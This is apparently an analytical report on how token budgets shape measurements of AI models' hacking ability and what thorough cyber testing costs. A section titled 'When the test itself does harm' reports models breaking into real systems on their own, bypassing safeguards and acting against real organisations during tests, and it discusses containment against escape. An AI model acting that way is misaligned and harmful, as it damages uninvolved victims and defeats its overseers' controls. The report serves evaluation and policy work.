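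The two gains of 0.3 points have different explanations. On HealthBench the budget grew more than 600-fold and the score barely rose, so the token budget clearly wasn't limiting the models. On SWE-Bench Pro the budget was already large and less than doubled. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, covers smaller budgets and reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of the benefit on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore come before the usual budget runs out. On TerminalBench the score rose nearly as fast per doubling as on FrontierMath, and the total gain looks small only because the budget grew by less than half a doubling.

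These figures are averages over models that behaved very differently. The gain on FrontierMath, for example, has a margin of plus or minus 11 points, and the benchmark had only 12 tasks.

How the runs ended helps to explain the differences. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model submitted nearly the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 92% of the runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended this way, and only 8% used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third used up their tokens. A tester can cheaply check how failed runs ended. If hardly any reached the token cap, raising it will not change the score much, although a better scaffold or prompt still might.

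AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an exploit. Hacking allows this kind of checking, unlike answering medical questions. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't neatly fit the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models gained almost 12 points without tools. McFadyen and colleagues offer a similar account as one possible interpretation but did not test it directly.

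The tester must also decide whether to spend a given number of tokens on one long run or several short ones. On TerminalBench, one run of 10 million tokens solved 66% of tasks on average. Ten runs of a million tokens each solved 72%, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. However, the short runs did better only when the total budget was above 5 million tokens, and they helped newer models less. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison for cyber tasks, but the TerminalBench results are a reason not to test the newest models with many short runs in place of a few long ones.

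### What newer models do with the extra tokens

A newer model can beat an older one on the same benchmark in several ways, and they have different implications for the test budget. McFadyen and colleagues separate three:

- Reach is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two separate runs.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes to solve a task within its reach.

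On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved in reach, reliability and efficiency, and efficiency improved more than it did on any other benchmark. A fixed budget therefore goes further over time on tasks that older models could already solve. But the gains in reach and reliability were greatest on the harder tasks, which a small budget is most likely to cut short. Two models can score about the same on a small budget because both finish the easy tasks, then score differently when the tester raises the budget.

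Requiring two successes rules out flukes, but it also means that reach can understate what a model can do. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in any one run, it has only about a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. McFadyen and colleagues would usually count such a task as out of reach, even though an attacker could keep trying.

According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. AISI had not yet published the work behind this figure in July 2026, when it described a technical paper on breaking down the curves as forthcoming. If the figure is correct, testers can't assume that a newer model has all of an older model's abilities and test only for new ones.

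A token cap affects harder tasks more because they take more tokens. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human takes with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures grow much faster than the stated relationship, under which an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. It seems clear that longer tasks take more tokens, but the figures are too imprecise for setting a budget, and individual tasks vary a great deal around the trend.

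This helps explain why success rises with the logarithm of the budget. If the task lengths in a collection are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget brings a similar number of new tasks within range. The overall curve can then rise smoothly even if, for any given task, the model either succeeds fairly soon after the minimum or never does.

A rising curve therefore does not show that a run stuck at 10 million tokens has a good chance of succeeding by 50 million. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes a related point about time-horizon curves. Data pooled over many tasks cannot separate changes in an agent's risk of failure during a task from differences between tasks, but repeated runs of the same task can. This is a reason to run each hard task many times at a high token cap, because five runs give little information about any one task.

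### Results on cyber ranges

Cyber ranges show the effect of the budget most clearly because an attack has to succeed at many steps in a row. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines across four network sections, according to The Decoder, and the model starts without any passwords. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With the 2.5 million tokens AISI uses to measure time horizons, every model would have seemed unable to take over the network.

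The scores for partial progress also depend on the budget. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each of the strongest models ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and was still making progress at the cap, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. According to The Decoder, AISI's chart of a later round of tests shows the curves for older models such as GPT-4o levelling off early, while those for the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens.

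AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as often as the first version. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Later in May, AISI gave the figure as three of ten.

Ten runs are too few to rank these models with confidence, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. For some older models, the curves are even less reliable at high budgets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five that could continue to 100 million.

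McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off. In their view, Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, whereas Mythos Preview had already finished most of the steps and had few left to gain. Both curves were flat at the cap, so a tester needs to check how high the score is before treating a plateau as reassuring.

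By December 2026, testing the strongest models required a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12 runs, and that a technical fault cut the other one short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

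According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours. If AISI had kept the cap of 50 million tokens from its capture-the-flag tests, at least half of these successes would have counted as failures, and a model that never failed would have scored 50% or less. Similarly, a one-day time limit would have excluded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes, which took a median of 42.6 hours.

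The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach internal systems that should have been out of range at the start. The network had automated protection on its machines but no human defenders, and AISI had disabled some of the security features built into Windows. The Last Ones has even weaker defences. In both ranges, a model can keep trying until its tokens run out. In a monitored network, every additional hour would give the defenders another chance to notice the intruder, so a larger token budget would probably help less.

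The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI expects that the models could do better still, and describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The two Astra models passed the test every time, so it cannot show how much further their ability goes.

### Time horizons and trends

AISI has also measured how much a low token cap shortens a model's time horizon. It estimated that one recent model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes on capture-the-flag tasks with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. If a policy required stronger safeguards for models that can reliably complete eight-hour tasks, these models would cross the threshold only when tested with the larger budget.

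The 14-hour estimate is uncertain, partly because it is longer than any task the AI Security Institute (AISI) had described. In May, the longest task in the collection took a human 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI could not calculate horizons then without its low cap. For the July estimates, it used a logistic curve with a penalty term, which can produce a finite answer even when there are almost no failures. But the answer then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

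The two-hour estimate is puzzling as well. In AISI's May results, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every run with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. A model whose success rate drops to 80% on two-hour tasks should have failed many of these runs. The newest models may fail mainly on certain shorter tasks, which pull the fitted curve down. If so, a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for these models, and neither horizon can be read simply as the length of task a model can handle. The comparison between budgets is probably more reliable than the number of hours.

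The comparison also suggests that the token cap wasn't the only obstacle. AISI's fit implies that a task that takes a human twice as long needs at most twice as many tokens. If so, a model limited only by the cap could handle tasks at least 20 times as long with 20 times the budget, but the estimated horizon grew only about sevenfold. Some of the remaining failures presumably reflect a lack of skill, although the shortage of long tasks may also have lowered the estimate.

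Multiplying the horizon by a given factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's software tasks. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Improving from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours. If cyber tasks behave similarly, an older model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 20 minutes with a larger budget has gained much less than one whose horizon grows from two hours to 14 hours. This is only a possibility, because nobody has yet published the same analysis for AISI's tasks.

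The test budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI's fitted trend in horizons is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. This is because newer models gain more from the larger budget.

AISI earlier estimated that cyber horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens were doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate covers models since late 2024, whereas the 60% figure compares two lines fitted to a shorter period, so the two can't be combined into a valid doubling time for the larger budget. Both figures also rest on few models. Leaving out any single model moved the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both well above the trend.

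A low cap on the test budget therefore leads forecasters to predict that models will cross a threshold later than they actually will, because it understates both how close today's models are to the threshold and how quickly they are approaching it. A trend measured under a fixed cap applies only to attackers who never spend more than that cap.

### Do the gains level off?

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), however, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he examined. He mainly wanted to know whether limits on training computation would still work if developers could make up for less training by running models for longer. He wrote the post as a fellow of the technical governance programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for an international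 halt to the development of superintelligence, but it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

Part of the apparent conflict with AISI's finding that newer models keep gaining from larger budgets is a matter of wording. When success rises with the logarithm of the budget, returns diminish from the start. If every doubling adds five points, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens takes 1 million extra tokens, while going from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million for the same gain. This curve appears to flatten on a linear scale but is a straight line on AISI's logarithmic scale. AISI and Ruiloba Portilla agree that each extra token adds less than the one before. The remaining question is whether further doublings eventually add nothing.

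The studies also measure different things. AISI follows the same model on the same tasks as the cap rises. Ruiloba Portilla compares different models, grouping published results by the number of tokens each model used and averaging the ten best scores in each group. The model or its settings determined that number, not a cap varied by a tester. A model may use many tokens because it is failing to solve the tasks, which would lower the average in a high-token group even if every model in it would have done worse with fewer tokens. His plateaus are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a tester raises the cap for a particular model.

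His benchmarks also differ. They include GPQA (science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), but no hacking tasks. A model usually cannot test its answers to such questions against the outside world. The strongest models also score so highly on some of these benchmarks that they have little room to improve.

McFadyen and colleagues and Ruiloba Portilla both used Humanity's Last Exam, and their results on it are close. Without feedback, five of the six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off before the cap of 5 million tokens. So AISI's researchers also find plateaus on the kind of task that Ruiloba Portilla studied, which suggests that the choice of tasks explains much of the difference between AISI's findings and Ruiloba Portilla's.

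Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally risen over time, with exceptions on some benchmarks. This fits AISI's view that newer models can make use of larger budgets. A token cap chosen to capture nearly all of last year's gains may therefore be too low for this year's models.

AISI reports that newer models gain more from each increase in budget, especially on harder tasks, while Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in the gain per token. His one comparison of matched models gives some support to both findings. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and used about nine times as much computation to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests how well an agent uses tools while talking to customers, the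 smaller model gained more. He thinks extra tokens help the stronger model more when the tasks are hard, and the weaker one more when they are easy enough for both.

For decisions about cyber capability, AISI's evidence deserves more weight because it concerns hacking tasks and changes only the budget. Ruiloba Portilla's results are still a good reason not to assume that the gains will continue indefinitely, and Sonnet 4.5 got stuck on a cyber range long before reaching 100%. Nobody has established where the newest models level off on hacking tasks that are still difficult for them. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the latest models kept improving with more than 100 million tokens, twice the largest budget in the March experiment.

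## What thorough cyber testing costs

If the latest models keep improving past 100 million tokens, testers must pay for very long runs to see their full ability. The recorded prices are fairly low. In its March 2026 experiment with Irregular, the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent about $10 per run on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and every run cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

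Failed runs can account for most of the spending on a test, because a run stops when the model succeeds but otherwise often continues to the limit. In one challenge described in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, the model had to move between machines and exploit a publicly known flaw. The average run cost $40.18, while the average successful run cost $7.15. About 4% of runs succeeded, so failed runs accounted for more than 99% of the spending.

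Irregular asks testers who report an unsolved task to state how much they spent before giving up. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. At AISI's prices, five failed runs at the 50-million-token limit would cost less than $300, which many criminals could afford.

### From one run to a whole suite

The cost of testing grows with the number of tasks and repeats. The capture-the-flag data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed cover 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs per model, which would cost $3,550 at $10 a run. This is an estimate rather than a recorded cost, because AISI's average comes from a different selection of tasks and models. Even at $60 a run, the total would be $21,300. In the earlier worked example, a thorough test was worth $1.9 million even to a developer that bore a tenth of the damage.

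Longer runs would cost much more. If a $60 run used all 50 million tokens, it cost $1.20 per million. At that price, a run of a billion tokens would cost $1,200, and 355 of them would cost $426,000. Runs of this length already happen outside cybersecurity. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

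More precise results also cost more. A tester needs up to about 96 runs to measure the success rate on one task to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. At $10 a run, doing this for all 71 tasks would cost up to about $68,000.

Measuring how a model's accuracy changes with the number of attempts is harder than measuring a single success rate. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, study a method in which a model gives several answers and a checking program picks the best. They calculate that, on a benchmark of 100 questions, a simple design needs 192,000 answers to measure accuracy to within about three points at 64 different numbers of attempts. If each answer cost as much as an AISI hacking run, the test would cost $1.9 million. They also show that testers can avoid much of this cost by returning to the same questions.

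Testing costs also differ between models. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, gave three models the same tasks, which were not chosen to test hacking. At list prices, 666 runs cost about $3,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $9,000 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with GPT-6 Astra. If the costs of hacking runs differed in the same proportion, a suite that cost $3,550 with Sol would cost about $14,200 with Astra.

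*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that a single run on one of AISI's cyber ranges costs $3,000 to $5,000, based on multiplying the cap of 100 million tokens by prices of $30 and $50 per million. At $1.20 per million, the same run would cost $120. The estimates probably differ because $30 and $50 are prices for text that a model writes, while most of the tokens in a long run are earlier messages that the model reads again, for which developers usually charge much less. The higher estimate is therefore probably too high, but AISI's recorded prices come from models released by November 2025 and may be too low for the newest ones.

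The table collects these calculations. AISI's range tests normally use ten runs per model.

| Test of one model | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 tasks, five runs each, at AISI's average price | 355 | $10 | $3,550 |
| 71 tasks, five runs each, at AISI's highest price | 355 | $60 | $21,300 |
| 71 tasks, 96 runs each, at AISI's average price | 6,816 | $10 | $68,160 |
| 71 tasks, five runs each, a billion tokens per run | 355 | $1,200 | $426,000 |
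| Cyber range, 100 million tokens per run at $1.20 per million | 10 | $120 | $1,200 |
| Cyber range, 100 million tokens per run at $30 to $50 per million | 10 | $3,000 to $5,000 | $30,000 to $50,000 |

### Why the longest tasks take most of the money

AISI's finding that longer tasks need more tokens takes the form of a power law:

*N* = *cT*^*a*

Here *T* is the time a skilled human needs for a task, *N* is the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, and *c* is a constant. AISI estimates that the exponent *a* is between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

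Suppose a suite's four tasks take a human 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. If token use rises in proportion to human time (an exponent of 1), the longest task uses 90% of the tokens. With an exponent of 0.7, it still uses 80%. A tester could save most of the bill by dropping that task, but would learn nothing directly about attacks that take a human more than two hours.

Testing will cost more than the formula predicts, because AISI fitted it to the cheapest success on each task, while a tester pays for slower successes and failures too. The fit may also understate how steeply costs rise, since the data cannot include tasks that need more tokens than any tester has allowed. AISI's rule of thumb for minute-, hour- and week-long tasks also implies an exponent well above 1.

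*Think Fast* (2026) found a steeper relationship, using questions rather than tasks for agents with tools. It compared models by the difficulty of the questions they could answer, measured both in human time and in the reasoning tokens another model needed. A tenfold increase in human time went with about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent of roughly 1.2. Because the settings differ, this result does not contradict AISI's, but it suggests that testers should not rely on costs rising more slowly than task length.

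Outsiders cannot yet check AISI's fit in detail. In July 2026, AISI described the work as forthcoming, and its blog had listed no paper on it by late October. For now, the power law is a reasonable guide to which tasks will be expensive, but not to the cost of any single task.

### Building tasks and measuring people

Making the tasks can cost far more than running them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

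At those prices, 71 tasks with one purchased flaw each would cost $3.6 million to $7.1 million, at least a thousand times the $3,550 token bill. A tester could spread the cost by using the same flaws to test several models. However, a flaw stops being a good test once its details become public, and keeping it secret leaves the software's users exposed to attack.

Testing models on known flaws costs less. *BountyBench* uses 40 flaws with rewards of $10 to $30,485, in 25 real software systems. Each system still required manual setup, including installing software, starting servers and filling databases. Published flaws may also have appeared in a model's training data.

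Cyber ranges need specialist builders and a lot of equipment. SpecterOps, an outside security firm, says on its sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI* that AISI credits it with designing and building AISI's ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, so ten simultaneous runs require about 200. Builders must also keep producing harder ranges as models solve the old ones, and ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. Cisco told Axios that it had built its own to test its new security models because it had no better way of measuring them.

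Some agents also use paid services. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tracked spending on tokens, web searches and internet-domain records in a defensive security exercise. The paid services added materially to the cost of several runs. A token limit does not control this spending, so a tester with a fixed budget also needs a dollar limit.

Measuring how long tasks take people is another large expense. Nguyen and Fithian describe how engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each of METR's 228 software tasks, or roughly 900 attempts in total. Four attempts at a 20-hour cyber range would take 80 hours of expert time. At an assumed $100 an hour, which may be low for skilled hackers, that would cost $8,000, compared with $1,200 for ten AI runs at $1.20 per million tokens. The tester need not repeat the measurement for every new model, but its cost helps explain why AISI relies on estimates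 for many of its longer tasks.

Staff must also read the records of runs to find refusals, broken tasks and cheating. Larger budgets make those records longer, so spending more on tokens without hiring more reviewers could leave more results unchecked.

### Access and time before release

Outside testers often cannot spend their testing budgets in the time they are given. Some told Axios that they now get only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

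If all 355 runs used their full 50 million tokens, the model would process 17.75 billion tokens. A connection that handled two million tokens a minute would need about six days, or about 18 days if three testers shared the connection equally. Most runs would end sooner, but testers also need time to fix problems and repeat faulty runs. Cyber ranges take even longer. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardest range took a median of 42.6 hours, so ten such runs in a row would take almost 18 days. A tester with one week would have to run them in parallel, which the usage limit might not allow.

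Extra testing time is expensive for the developer. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, each day of delay postpones about $2.7 million of revenue, several hundred times the $3,550 token bill. Ten days would postpone about $27 million, roughly what the thorough test in the worked example was worth to a developer that bore all the harm. The delay may cost less than this, because customers can buy later and the developer doesn't pay to serve them in the meantime, or more if customers sign long contracts with a competitor.

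Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that waiting until just before public release to test a model is too late, because a dangerous model can do harm during training or internal tests. Earlier testing would also be less likely to delay the release. But a model changes during training, so testers would have to repeat at least some of the tests on later versions. Five rounds of the 355-run suite would cost only $17,750 in tokens at $10 a run. Developers would also have to give outsiders access to unfinished models, which is a larger obstacle than the cost of repeating tests.

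Developers currently grant such access mostly by choice. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess, and that short deadlines, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem to follow from this. His argument is convincing for deadlines and access, which the developer controls, but less so for the price of benchmarks, because an unpublished flaw would cost just as much if testers had a legal right to examine the model.

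### What holds back different testers

Public testing bodies have very different budgets. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and the equivalent US agency's at $10 million. It also reports that the British government granted AISI £240 million in 2025.

In October 2026, the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the same exchange rate, £66 million is about $89 million. At $1.20 per million tokens, that would pay for about 208 suites of 355 runs, with a billion tokens per run, if AISI spent it on nothing else. The US agency's $10 million would pay for 23 suites.

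These comparisons suggest that AISI can afford the tokens to test a few important models thoroughly. It is more likely to run short of skilled staff, sufficiently hard tasks or time with an unreleased model. The US agency can afford less testing, because one suite of billion-token runs would take about 4% of its annual budget.

Money is a more immediate limit for small research groups. The experiments in *AgentTime* used model access worth about $86,000 at list prices and about $7,000 of rented hardware. Cost kept the researchers from adding more model families. They ran each task only once at each requested length, apart from a few repeats, so they could not separate a model's response to the request from ordinary variation between runs. A group with this budget could afford AISI's suite at $10 a run, but not a suite that used a billion tokens per run.

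Developers have the most access and can run their own models without paying list prices. For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, AISI's £66 million annual budget equals a little over three days' revenue. Such a company can easily afford the tokens. If it tests too little, the more likely reasons are the cost of delay, a shortage of good tasks or staff, and a weak incentive to test when outsiders bear most of the harm.

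Developers could give outside testers free use of their models. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits and access for a British biosecurity programme. That is more than the new funding for AISI. Similar credits for cyber testing would cover much of the token bill, but would make testers even more dependent on the companies they assess. Government money for staff and tasks therefore seems more valuable to independent testers than the same amount in credits.

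Irregular recommends spending on evaluation in proportion to the damage that misuse could cause. This is a sensible way to direct money towards tests of hacking rather than tests of harmless skills, but it does not determine how much to spend on a particular model, because a test's value can fall as the stakes rise, as it did in the worked example. The tester also has to decide whether extra money would be better spent on tokens, staff time or a new task.

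### When the test itself does harm

Cyber tests can also harm people who aren't involved in them. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during tests. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. At least one developer halted some of its testing.

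The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Moving tests earlier would therefore not make them safe without better containment.

The token bill excludes this harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one test in a thousand causes $10 million of damage. The expected harm is then $10,000 per test, almost three times the $3,550 spent on tokens. Even rare accidents could therefore outweigh the visible cost of testing. Victims bear much of the damage, so a tester that considers only its own budget will spend too little on prevention.

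A larger test budget may increase risk, because a longer run gives a model more opportunities to leave the intended environment. Testers also often switch off safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. Both choices make a test more informative about capability, so the most thorough tests need the strongest containment.

The cheapest way to find new flaws could be especially dangerous. Canal told Axios that one leading AI company had dismissed his concern about the price of unpublished flaws, saying its model could use the open internet to find new ones. That would save the tester $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, but the model could then reach real systems during the test.

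A safer test environment must block routes to outside systems but still give the model enough software and machines for a realistic exercise. Engineers may need to copy services the model would otherwise reach over the internet, check the barriers before each test, and watch for attempts to get past them. Someone must be able to stop a run at any hour, which matters more when runs last for days. These measures add equipment and staff costs and may slow the test. Heavy isolation may also make the network less like a real one, so some of the extra spending goes on restoring realism.

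Over two weeks, AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used AI models to search a non-public copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and fixed several real problems. After the 2026 incidents, AISI announced further security changes to its tests and acknowledged that work remained. The British government also set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will also handle incidents outside testing, so only part of its cost is a cost of testing.

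Chan doubts that containment can fully solve the problem, because it is hard to build a secure environment for a system much more intelligent than its designers. Halting testing may then be the safest response to an accident, but during the halt developers and governments learn less about what new models can do, and attackers can still use any model already deployed. Pausing the release of untested models as well would limit that danger, but it would further delay the developer and its customers.

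## What underestimated cyber capability does to estimates of economic value

A success rate is a poor guide to what a skill is worth because it leaves out the cost of retrying. In December 2025, Irregular proposed that testers also report the expected cost per success. A test budget that is too small can inflate this figure and make a valuable or dangerous model look worthless.

### Why a low score can mean a cheap attack

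If a run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* runs on average, so its expected cost is *c*/*p*.

In one challenge run by Irregular, the model had to exploit a program that used a cryptographic scheme incorrectly. It succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but the average run cost $3.81, so a success cost $3.81 / 0.017, or about $224. In the network challenge described earlier, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 each, so a success cost $965. The model succeeded more often in the network challenge, but each success cost about four times as much. Part of the difference in cost arises because Irregular stopped runs after 100 steps in the cryptographic challenge and after 1,000 in the network challenge.

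A success on the cryptographic challenge costs $224 on average, which many criminals could afford. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a task as practically solved when a success costs so little. An attacker who spent $224 would still have a 36% chance of failing every time, and would need to spend about $670 for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The estimates can also be very uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give Irregular's rate of 4.16%. If the rate did come from a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for the cost per success would run from about $190 to $38,000.

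These calculations assume that runs are independent, so that one failure does not change the chances of the next run. That assumption is reasonable when the tester resets the same system before each run. It is wrong if a broken tool spoils every run, and it can mislead when the success rate is an average over many systems. For example, a model might break into 1.7% of systems every time and never get into the rest. An attacker would then gain nothing by retrying on the same system and would have to try others.

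Even when every run fails, the failures set a lower bound on the cost per success. If the true success rate were 3%, 100 independent runs would all fail about 5% of the time. So a tester who sees 100 failures can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 3%. At $3.81 a run, the average cost per success could be as low as $127, even though the tester spent $381 without seeing a success.

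By the same reasoning, after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than about 30. The true cost per success could therefore be as low as a third of what the tester spent. A task that is still unsolved after $10,000 of runs probably costs at least $3,300 to solve.

Irregular treats zero successes as a sign that a task is probably beyond the model's ability. That inference seems too strong for samples of the usual size. A model with a 1.7% success rate would fail 100 runs in a row about 18% of the time, so a tester could have recorded the $224 attack as impossible.

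Rarer successes are even easier to miss. lucavauda's blog post *Failure got cheap* describes 1,000 attempts with Anthropic's Mythos that cost less than $20,000 in total and found a flaw that human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed for 27 years. If only one of the 1,000 attempts found it, a tester who stopped after 100 would have had a 90% chance of missing it.

### What a success is worth to different users

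The cost per success is most useful for an attacker who can retry. Irregular has in mind criminals who attack many organisations, need to get into only a few of them, and suffer little when an attempt fails. They profit when the average gain from a success exceeds the cost per success, *c*/*p*.

For an attacker who can retry, a longer run isn't always better value. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At the earlier price of $1.20 per million tokens, a short run costs up to $2.40 and a long one up to $60, so each success costs at most $48 with short runs and $200 with long ones. A short test would not greatly distort an estimate of the skill's value to this attacker, but it would if no short run could succeed, as AISI found on The Last Ones.

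An attacker for whom failure is costly has to do a different calculation. A spy agency that trips an alarm may alert the target, provoke a political response or lose its way in. If each failure does damage worth *L*, the expected cost of reaching one success is

(*c* + (1 − *p*)*L*) / *p*.

In AISI's example, long runs cost less per success than short ones once a failure costs more than about $9. If a failure costs $1,000, a success costs about $19,000 with short runs and $2,500 with long ones. A test that used only short runs would make the attack look more than seven times as expensive as it is. If the first failure closes the route for good, the attacker cannot retry, and the success rate matters more than the cost per success.

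A defender or software company that buys the same skill can usually retry without such consequences, because it owns the system and can test a copy. But it has to pay people to check the model's reports, including false ones. It also wants to find most of the flaws, whereas an attacker may need only one.

False reports are already a problem for companies that pay outsiders to find flaws. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a paper on how anti-spam measures affect these companies' profits, cites the bounty platform Bugcrowd's new rules against "AI-slop submissions".

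A larger budget may also add less value in defence than in attack. *Beyond Success Rate* compares security agents at fixed cost levels, using hacking challenges and investigations of past intrusions. The paper finds that success in investigations depends less on the reasoning budget than on disciplined tool use and choosing which extra data to buy. A low-budget test might therefore value a model's defensive skill about right but greatly undervalue its attacking skill.

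### Cyber results stated in money

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report cyber results in dollars. The most direct evidence comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that a successful attack on one often causes an immediate and irreversible loss, and that researchers can copy a real contract into an isolated environment and have a model attack the copy. They can then count the simulated money the model steals instead of estimating what a flaw is worth.

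*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from 541 real attacks. On the 200 cases used to test exploitation, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 made a simulated profit of $57.4 million and cost $2.39 per case to run. The total cost was about $478, so each dollar spent produced about $120,000 of simulated profit.

No attacker should expect that return, because the researchers chose contracts with flaws that someone had already exploited. A real attacker must also pay to search contracts with no usable flaw. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, measured how much this added cost matters.

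The researchers first tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent had 60 minutes per attempt and up to eight attempts. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts and stole $550.1 million in simulation. To reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training, the researchers also separately analysed the 34 contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million.

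GPT-5 then searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, once each. This cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694 in total, a success rate of 0.07%. The average cost per flaw was $1,738 and the average revenue was $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 per flaw.

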